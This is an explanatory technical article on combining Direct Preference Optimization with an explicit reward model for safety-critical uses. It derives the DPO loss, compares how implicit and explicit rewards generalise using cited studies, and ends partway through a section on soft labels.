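# Combining Direct Preference Optimization with an explicit reward model in safety-critical systems

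## Preference training, reward models and critical uses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each prompt in the data has two answers and a label marking the better one, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO does not need a scoring model, but some developers still use one at some stage, and a system that combines the two is a hybrid pipeline.

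The case for adding an explicit reward model to Direct Preference Optimization is strongest where a wrong answer can injure someone, such as in medicine or driving. Most of the evidence comes from chat benchmarks and small models, and the main difficulty is judging how much of it applies to such uses.

The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which has usually had some supervised training on good example answers. Developers keep a frozen copy of the reference model to measure how far the policy has moved from it.

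### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

In the standard method, developers sample two answers to a prompt from the reference model and ask a person to pick the better one. The chosen answer, $y_w$, and the rejected answer, $y_l$, form a preference pair. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give the usual reason for asking for a comparison, which is that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score. A physician may struggle to say whether an answer about warfarin deserves six or seven out of ten, but still see at once that it is better than another answer.

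Often no physician judges the answers. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, reports that most of the popular preference data sets are now synthetic, meaning that a strong language model picks the better answer. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two models from 2025, took their chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. Such a label records which model wrote the answer and is no evidence that anyone checked the facts.

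Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden quality score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

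Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

An explicit reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that produces a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, and adjust the parameters $\phi$ to minimise

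$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The reward model's loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt therefore changes no predicted preference. Because the data don't set a zero point, a score of 4 on a question about insulin can't be compared with a score of 4 on a question about brakes until someone calibrates the scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

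The Bradley-Terry assumption can also be false. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training still has a well-defined target in such cases, which is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed preferences, with each comparison weighted by how often it occurs in the data. A rare comparison therefore has little influence, even if it concerns a serious matter.

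Preference training can also fail, less obviously, when preferences depend on information missing from the learner's input. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that in this case, if pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank answers by their average chance of winning a comparison, not by their expected utility. Suppose drug A works slightly better than drug B for nine patients in ten but kills the tenth, who has an allergy. The labellers see each patient's record, but the prompt omits it. Drug A wins 90% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, because the labels record which drug won but not by how much. DPO has the same problem because it also assumes the Bradley-Terry model.

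### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, RLHF trains the policy to maximise

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the expected reward of the policy's own answers. The other is a penalty on drift, and it uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over answers that the policy produces:

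$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two agree exactly, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference model would seldom give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, training could push the policy towards answers unlike those on which the reward model is accurate, where a high score is weak evidence of a good answer. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

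Developers have usually optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Throughout training, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy toward higher scores. Rafailov and colleagues describe the procedure as complex and often unstable. It also takes a lot of compute, because it involves training several language models and sampling from one of them inside the training loop.

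### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO begins with the same objective and solves it on paper. Put both terms under one expectation, flip the sign and divide by $\beta$. Maximising the RLHF objective is then the same as finding

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution over answers:

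$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ is just the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take the logarithm of $\pi^*$, substitute it into the bracket above, and the bracket becomes $\log(\pi/\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The average of the log-ratio is itself a KL divergence, so the problem now reads

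$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] - \log Z(x)\big]$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

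Unfortunately nobody can compute this directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. The trick in DPO is to run the formula backwards and solve it for the reward. Write $\rho^*(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log[\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, which is positive when the optimal policy makes an answer more likely than the reference model does. Then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

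The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Subtract, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels:

$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho^*(x,y_w) - \beta\,\rho^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

(The missing zero point, a nuisance for anyone who wants to read reward scores as measurements, is exactly what makes DPO possible.) It remains to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, whose log-ratio is $\rho_\theta(x,y) = \log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, and to fit it to the labelled pairs by maximum likelihood, which gives the DPO loss:

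$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replacing the reward model's score. This quantity is the implicit reward. Every DPO-trained policy has one, though it may not rank answers as accurately as a separate reward model would.

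### One pair, with numbers

Take $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments. Suppose that partway through training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, about a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. Then

$$\text{margin} = 0.2 - (-0.3) = 0.5, \qquad \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln 0.62 \approx 0.47$$

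At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, the margin is zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. So training has made some progress on this pair.

The next update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. Its strength is $\beta$ times the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong ordering, here $0.1 \times 0.38 = 0.038$. If the policy had ranked the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, the strength would be 0.062, so pairs that the policy gets wrong have a stronger effect. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

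Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47, because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. But the chosen answer would then be less likely than it was at the start, an effect called likelihood displacement.

A small $\beta$ can strongly amplify a mild preference. A 62% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy has a log-ratio gap of 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by $e^5$, or about 148. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the original summarisation experiment, the factor is 2.7. A slight majority among labellers can therefore become near-certainty in the policy's behaviour. RLHF has the same optimum and so the same property, which is a more serious concern for a hospital than for a chatbot developer.

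### How far the equivalence reaches

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. This result concerns what the formula can represent and does not guarantee what a finite network will learn from finite data. Offline DPO computes its loss only on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand, so the policy's behaviour on other answers depends on how the network generalises. An RLHF policy keeps producing new answers during training and gets a score for each, and this difference is the main opportunity for a hybrid pipeline to improve on offline DPO.

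In early experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, plain DPO beat human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. Human judges comparing the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Both methods did much worse on news articles, which they were tested on without retraining. DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 36% there, and PPO, which dropped further, won 26% of the time. The largest models had 6 billion parameters, but size is no longer a concern, since Lambert counts Llama 3 Instruct and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4 among the models trained with DPO or a variant. The remaining doubt is whether the results apply to safety-critical tasks, because a bad summary of a forum post hurts nobody and a win rate doesn't measure how bad the losing answers were.

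### What makes a use safety-critical

Knight (2002), in *Safety Critical Systems*, gives the usual definition: a system is safety-critical if its failure might endanger human life, lead to substantial economic loss or cause extensive environmental damage. Examples include pacemakers, flight controls and ambulance dispatch. Because the definition depends on the consequences of failure, it applies to a use of a model rather than to the model itself. The same model can be safety-critical when it checks drug interactions but not when it drafts birthday greetings. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, accordingly find that the most capable AI systems meet the definition "in some deployment contexts".

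Knight extends the definition to software that helps build other software, so a compiler is safety-critical if the program it compiles is. By the same reasoning, a reward model that runs only during training becomes safety-critical when the policy it helps train is put to a critical use.

Failures in such uses have to be rare because they are severe. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. An engineer relying on testing alone would need about 30,000 representative and independent trials without a failure to support that claim at 95% confidence. Two hundred flawless answers support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. Knight considers it impossible to verify the most dependable systems by testing.

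Average quality is a poor guide to such failures. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 language models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, after a radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to real harm. When the researchers replaced a single-step search for reference material with a multi-step one, mean accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, but high-risk errors also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3%. High-risk or unsafe errors that a model repeated consistently across samples rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. High-risk errors were also concentrated in certain questions. With no reference material, the high-risk error rate was 12.0% over the whole set but between 52.9% and 97.1% on each of the fifteen worst questions.

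The 0.7-point rise in high-risk errors is small, and the experiment varied retrieval rather than preference training, so it cannot show that DPO has the same effect. It does show that the two measures can diverge, and a DPO loss averaged over preference pairs has no term for severity.

Finally, the developer of a critical system has to convince other people that it is safe. IEEE's explainer *Safety Critical* includes evidence of reliability before deployment among the field's special requirements. In many industries that evidence takes the form of a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), following a British defence standard, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. AISI expects safety cases for AI to combine experimental results, reasons why a method should work, failed attempts by a motivated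 red team (people paid to break the system) and facts about the deployment.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write the safety argument at the end, after the model has been built and tests have found no problems. In aviation and nuclear power, developers start the argument during design and maintain it until the system is retired. For a hybrid pipeline, the argument would have to cover where the preference labels came from and what the reward model was good at, as well as the finished policy's scores.

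### Where an explicit reward model can enter

The original DPO experiments also used explicit scorers. For a film-review task, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions from the language model for each of 25,000 review openings and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six preference pairs per opening. On dialogue, they compared DPO with a baseline that sampled 128 answers to each prompt and kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better, with a small fraction of the computation per answer.

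A hybrid pipeline can use an explicit reward model in any of four places:

1. On fixed data, the reward model scores preference pairs collected before training, so that developers can filter, relabel or reweight them.
2. On new outputs, the reward model compares fresh answers from the current policy, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs.
3. In safety limits, a cost model, which scores harm separately from helpfulness, gives training a bound on harm to respect.
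4. At answer time, a run-time scorer rates each finished answer before release, and the system can then send it, replace it or refer it to a person.

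## Why a separate reward model can judge better than the trained policy

In all four of these uses, a hybrid pipeline depends on how well the explicit reward model and the DPO-trained policy's implicit reward each rank answers outside the training data. In theory, the two should give the same scores when trained on the same preference pairs, so the second model would add nothing. But real networks learn from a limited number of pairs, and their scores can differ on new answers. Researchers can measure the difference by training both on the same pairs and counting how often each scores the better answer of a new pair higher. The explicit reward model is usually more accurate when the wording of the answers changes, but often less accurate when the subject changes.

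### Two ways to compute a score

Both scores can start from copies of the same language model. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each token its last layer holds a list of numbers called a hidden representation. Write $h(x,y)$ for the representation after the whole prompt and answer. An explicit reward model multiplies each of those numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

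$$r_\phi(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

The list of weights $u$ is called a linear head. The implicit reward has no such head. It is a sum over the tokens of the answer, and each term compares the policy's probability for a token with the reference model's:

$$\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ the tokens before it. "Take your tablets with food" and "Have a meal when you take your medicine" give nearly the same advice. A good language model will have similar hidden representations for the two sentences, but their token sums have few terms in common.

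### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. In each experiment, they trained both on one of three preference data sets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They tested them on held-out pairs from the same data set and on pairs from five others. The explicit reward model did better in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs and in more than 90% of those on other data sets. Across five settings with shifted test data, the implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at most.

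In two of those settings, Lin and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They either kept the task and changed the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or kept the prompts and took the answers from a different model. The explicit reward model did better both times. The change of answers matters more for a hybrid pipeline, because the policy's own answers drift away from the original data as training goes on. (When the researchers used each score to label new answers for iterative DPO, the explicit one also produced the stronger policy.)

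An implicit reward that was more accurate than the explicit reward model on familiar data could be less accurate on other data. With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human-labelled conversations, the implicit reward was right on 75.3% of held-out pairs and the explicit reward model on 71.7%. On the other data sets, the implicit reward was right on 66.3% of pairs and the explicit reward model on 68.3%. However, with a smaller Gemma model trained on chatbot conversations, the implicit reward was about one percentage point more accurate than the explicit reward model on two of the unfamiliar sets.

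A 3-point gap is small compared with the error rates of both scores. On unfamiliar data, average accuracy ranged from 59% to 69%, so even the better score ranked about a third of the pairs incorrectly.

### Judging without being able to generate

One natural explanation for the gap is that the policy has two jobs. An explicit reward model only has to recognise a good answer, whereas raising an answer's implicit reward also makes the policy more likely to write it. If writing good answers is harder than recognising them, the implicit reward should lag behind. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this explanation and rejected it. (Yong Lin is an author of both papers.)

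Razin and colleagues ran their test on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, since each step must follow an existing link, but nobody knows a method that finds such routes quickly in every large network. They trained both scores on 1,000 networks of ten points each, starting from a one-billion-parameter language model. Each chosen answer was a valid cycle and each rejected answer was not.

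On 200 new networks, the policy's implicit reward ranked the valid cycle higher 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward model (98.0%). But when the policy had one attempt to write a cycle for each network in the training and test sets, it produced no valid cycles.

A policy can judge answers well but rarely write correct ones because its implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one while its total probability of giving a correct answer rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, that factor is about 148. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the policy could judge perfectly and still write one only about once in seven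 million.

### Words and meanings

Razin and colleagues trace the gap instead to what one training step does to the scores of other answers. To make the mathematics tractable, they assume that training leaves the hidden representations alone and adjusts only the final layer of weights. A small step on one preference pair then changes the explicit score of any other answer, $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$, by

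$$\Delta r_\phi(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar{x},\bar{y}) \cdot \big[h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the probability that the model gave to the wrong ordering. The words of the answer enter this formula only through the hidden representation. If $\bar{y}$ has a representation more closely aligned with that of the chosen answer than with that of the rejected one, its score rises, even if the answers have no words in common.

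In the simplest case for the implicit reward, every answer is a single token. The policy computes a token's probability by multiplying the prompt's hidden representation by a row of weights specific to that token. A training step on the pair "yes" over "no" changes only the rows for those two words. "Certainly" and "nope" therefore stay tied, and accuracy on unseen words stays at 50% however long training continues. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs can rank the unseen words correctly if the hidden representations already separate good answers from bad ones.

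With longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. Words that could fill the same place in a sentence share a fixed total probability, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely, and making "no" less likely leaves more probability for "nope". Razin and colleagues produced this effect with 80 prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement, each in one of four fixed phrasings. The explicit reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original phrasings perfectly. After the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right on only about 2% of the pairs.

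The experiment is artificial, because the models saw the same eight phrasings for fifty passes through the data. Real data sets express similar advice in many ways, which should weaken the effect. In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat data set, and tested them on 200 pairs from each of several sources. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the answers for some of the test sets. The average accuracies were:

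| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward model was more accurate on every version of the chat data, though rewording lowered its accuracy too. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, the implicit reward did as well or better. Training on mathematics gave a similar split. The explicit reward model scored 98.8% on the RewardBench mathematics pairs, compared with 51.5% for the implicit reward, but on code the implicit reward led by 74.0% to 60.4%.

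Razin and colleagues ruled out two further explanations for the explicit model's lead on reworded answers. The lead remained when they averaged the hidden representations of all the tokens in an answer, and also when they dropped the reference model from the implicit reward. They cannot yet explain the implicit reward's success on new subjects and leave that question to future work. This gap matters for medical systems, because applying a reward model trained on general chat to drug interactions changes both the subject and the wording. Neither team tested medical data.

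On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found the two kinds of score about equally accurate, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points on UltraFeedback. The amount of training data may explain much of the difference. Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 2,000 in the later experiment. They also tuned the training settings for each kind of score. If scarce data widens the gap, a separate reward model is most useful where expert labels are expensive, as they are in medicine.

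### When a model cannot represent the right answer

The original equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that the policy can take any form. A real network can produce only a limited set of policies, called its policy class. A reward model likewise has a limited class of scoring functions. If a class does not contain the right function, it is misspecified, and more data will not fix this.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out which method performs better in each case, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They judged each policy by the RLHF objective computed with the true reward. They included online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy during training, and assumed that the labels on those pairs follow people's true preferences.

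| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse, and going online may not help |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and the two classes are equally expressive | RLHF and offline DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
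| No | No, and the policy class is more expressive | Either can win |
| No | No, and the reward class is more expressive | Either can win |

DPO has the advantage in the third row because a weak reward model loses information from the preference pairs. Developers sometimes use reward models much smaller than their policies. Shi and colleagues mention a well-known case in which a 6-billion-parameter reward model was used to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

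There is reason to expect a policy to have a harder task than a reward model of the same size. The reward model scores a finished answer, but the policy has to choose each token before the rest of the answer exists, so its probabilities need to reflect how good the likely continuations are. To decide how probable "take" should be as the first word of a reply, for example, the policy needs to account for how often the reference model would go on to recommend a dangerous dose. The policy must therefore learn a mixture of the true reward and the reference model's habits, which can be complicated even when the reward itself is simple.

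Shi and colleagues compare the errors of a reward model and DPO in a toy problem with two-token answers. The problem has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward, and $n$ labelled pairs. A reward model that exploits this sparsity can reduce its error to the order of $k \log d / n$, but DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$ once $n$ is large enough. If ten of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's error is about a fourteenth of DPO's, ignoring constants.

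Achieving the theorem's rate requires a search over subsets of features, which is too slow for large problems. The fast alternative is guaranteed an error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is no better than the lower bound on DPO's error over the range of $n$ where that bound holds. The proof therefore establishes an advantage only for the slow method.

Small experiments with ordinary training pointed the same way. Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set with separate labels for the better answer and the safer one. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model increasingly outperformed the implicit reward on both kinds of label. In other runs, they weakened the policy or the reward model by freezing some of its layers, and RLHF and online DPO ranked in the order the theory predicts. Online DPO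 also moved further from the RLHF optimum as they increased the scale of the rewards, which could matter to a developer who wants to assign very large negative rewards to grave harms.

In the second row of the table, RLHF performs better because it optimises the policy directly against the reward, so a limited policy performs as well as it can. A hybrid pipeline still trains its policy with the DPO loss, so better labels from a reward model won't necessarily give it the same advantage. Online DPO can fall short in this case even with labels drawn from the true preferences.

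### How the choice of pairs can reverse a preference

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO converges to the closest match to the true preferences that the policy can express, with more frequent comparisons carrying more weight. Pukdee and colleagues found the same weighting for Bradley-Terry training generally. The frequencies matter only when the policy can't express the true reward, in which case they determine which errors DPO makes.

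Their example has one prompt and three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. B is the best. The policy has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities in the proportions

$$A : B : C = e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$$

At the start, $\theta = 0$, so each answer has probability one third and the average true reward is 2. Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely. No value of $\theta$ reproduces all three rewards.

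Suppose almost all the comparisons in the data are between A and C. A usually wins, as it should, and DPO raises $\theta$ to fit those results. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives A a probability of 67%, B 9% and C 24%. B, the best answer, has become the least likely, and the average true reward has fallen to about 1.85, lower than before training. This happens even though every comparison followed the true preferences and the supply of data was unlimited. If most of the comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have moved $\theta$ in the right direction.

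An explicit reward model that scores each answer separately would not make this mistake. With enough comparisons of every kind, it would rank the answers correctly regardless of the proportions of each kind, and RLHF could then use its scores to make B more likely. The example suggests that relabelling the existing pairs would not help a hybrid pipeline, because the labels are already correct. The reward model could help by changing which pairs the policy trains on.

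Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which does not need a reward model. It adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data, so that the margin in the DPO loss becomes

$$\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l$$

Without a restriction, the corrections $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. A penalty therefore limits them, approximately, to reward changes that would not affect the policy RLHF produces. In the three-answer example, A and B must receive the same correction. Adding 1.5 to both accounts for their lead over C, which leaves $\theta$ free to fit the preference for B over A.

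The repair improved accuracy in tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. The original model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. On the health questions, accuracy was 41.8% before training, 41.3% after DPO and 55.7% after AuxDPO. On the law questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 23.6%.

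Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants but not with RLHF or a hybrid pipeline, so their results do not show whether AuxDPO could replace a separate reward model. Their guarantee also requires a $\beta$ far above the values used in the original DPO experiments.

### Ranking accuracy and rare harmful answers

Ranking accuracy gives every test pair the same weight, so a developer who chooses a reward model by accuracy can pick the more dangerous one. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, and ten of them include an answer that could kill a patient. One model gets 50 pairs wrong, all on matters of style, and has an accuracy of 95%. Another gets only 20 wrong and has an accuracy of 98%, but its errors include all ten of the potentially lethal pairs.

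Results on pairs that concern safety can be far worse than the average. Lin and colleagues tested a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the safety section of RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%:

| Training data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 37.7% | 33.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 52.4% | 50.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 74.1% | 68.2% |

The explicit reward model scored higher each time, but by no more than 6 points. Changing its training data changed its score by 36 points. The test sets were small and the results come from one small model, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Even so, training a separate reward model on ordinary chat data did little for safety, and the only good results came from HH-RLHF, a dataset collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant.

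A correct ranking may also fail to prevent harm. If both answers recommend a fatal dose, the reward model ranks them correctly by scoring the slightly smaller dose higher. Accurate ranking also doesn't show that the policy will write safe answers. For example, the policy that recognised Hamiltonian cycles never produced one.

Ranking accuracy is informative about a rare harm when the test contains many pairs involving it. A random sample of chat data may contain none. Even a perfect score on 30 such pairs would be consistent with a true error rate of almost one in ten.

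## Using the reward model on a fixed set of preferences

Scoring the stored preference pairs once, before DPO begins, takes the least computation of any way to use an explicit reward model. The policy generates no answers during training, so the only extra work is training the reward model and running it once over the pairs. Developers of a safety-critical system also get a fixed table of pairs, labels and scores, which specialists can inspect before any policy learns from it.

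The offline methods differ in how far the reward model's scores can override the labels. A filter can only remove a pair, while a soft label can weaken or even reverse the preference. Regression does not use the label and trains the policy to reproduce those scores. All of these methods help most when many labels are wrong.

Two quantities appear in every method. The explicit margin is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and the implicit margin is the same difference in the policy's implicit reward:

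$$m_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l), \qquad m_\theta = \beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The logistic function turns $m_\phi$ and $m_\theta$ into probabilities that the labelled winner is better, $p_\phi = \sigma(m_\phi)$ and $p_\theta = \sigma(m_\theta)$. The DPO loss for one pair is then $-\log p_\theta$.

### Filtering and relabelling

A filter keeps a pair only if its explicit margin is above some threshold. This can remove many pairs, because margins in common preference data sets cluster around zero, which *Less is More* (2025) interprets as a sign of ambiguous labels. *Less is More* also found almost no correlation between explicit and implicit margins, so filtering by one keeps different pairs than filtering by the other. Its proposed selection method combines the two margins.

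Pairs with small margins seem to make poor training data. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 answers to each prompt, scored them, and trained DPO on pairs from different parts of the score range. Small margins gave weak results, and the best pairs usually combined an answer two standard deviations above the mean score with one two standard deviations below. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this choice gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than the conventional way of choosing pairs. One possible reason is that the highest score among 200 is often an overestimate.

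*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) objects that such filters treat quality as a property of the data alone, when a pair's usefulness also depends on the model and the training settings. A pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect on a DPO update, even if its label is accurate.

Relabelling goes further and swaps the two answers when the reward model scores the rejected one higher. Suppose specialists label 90% of medical pairs correctly and a general reward model ranks 70% of them correctly, about the best average accuracy that Lin and colleagues found on unfamiliar data. If the errors are independent, the label and the score conflict on 34 of every 100 pairs. The specialists are right on 27 of those and the reward model on seven, so automatic relabelling would raise the labels' error rate from 10%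 to 30%.

Dropping the 34 conflicting pairs would instead leave 66, of which three have wrong labels, an error rate of 4.5%. But the reward model makes most of its mistakes on material that was rare in its training data, so this filter could remove most of the correct pairs about a rare drug reaction while keeping nearly all the pairs about headaches. Sending the conflicting pairs back to a specialist costs more but avoids this problem.

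### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the statement that one answer is better with a probability. If seven physicians out of ten prefer an answer, its soft label is 0.7. When there is only one vote per pair, the reward model's estimate $p_\phi$ can serve instead. The loss then weighs both possible orderings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\big[p_\phi \log p_\theta + (1-p_\phi)\log(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

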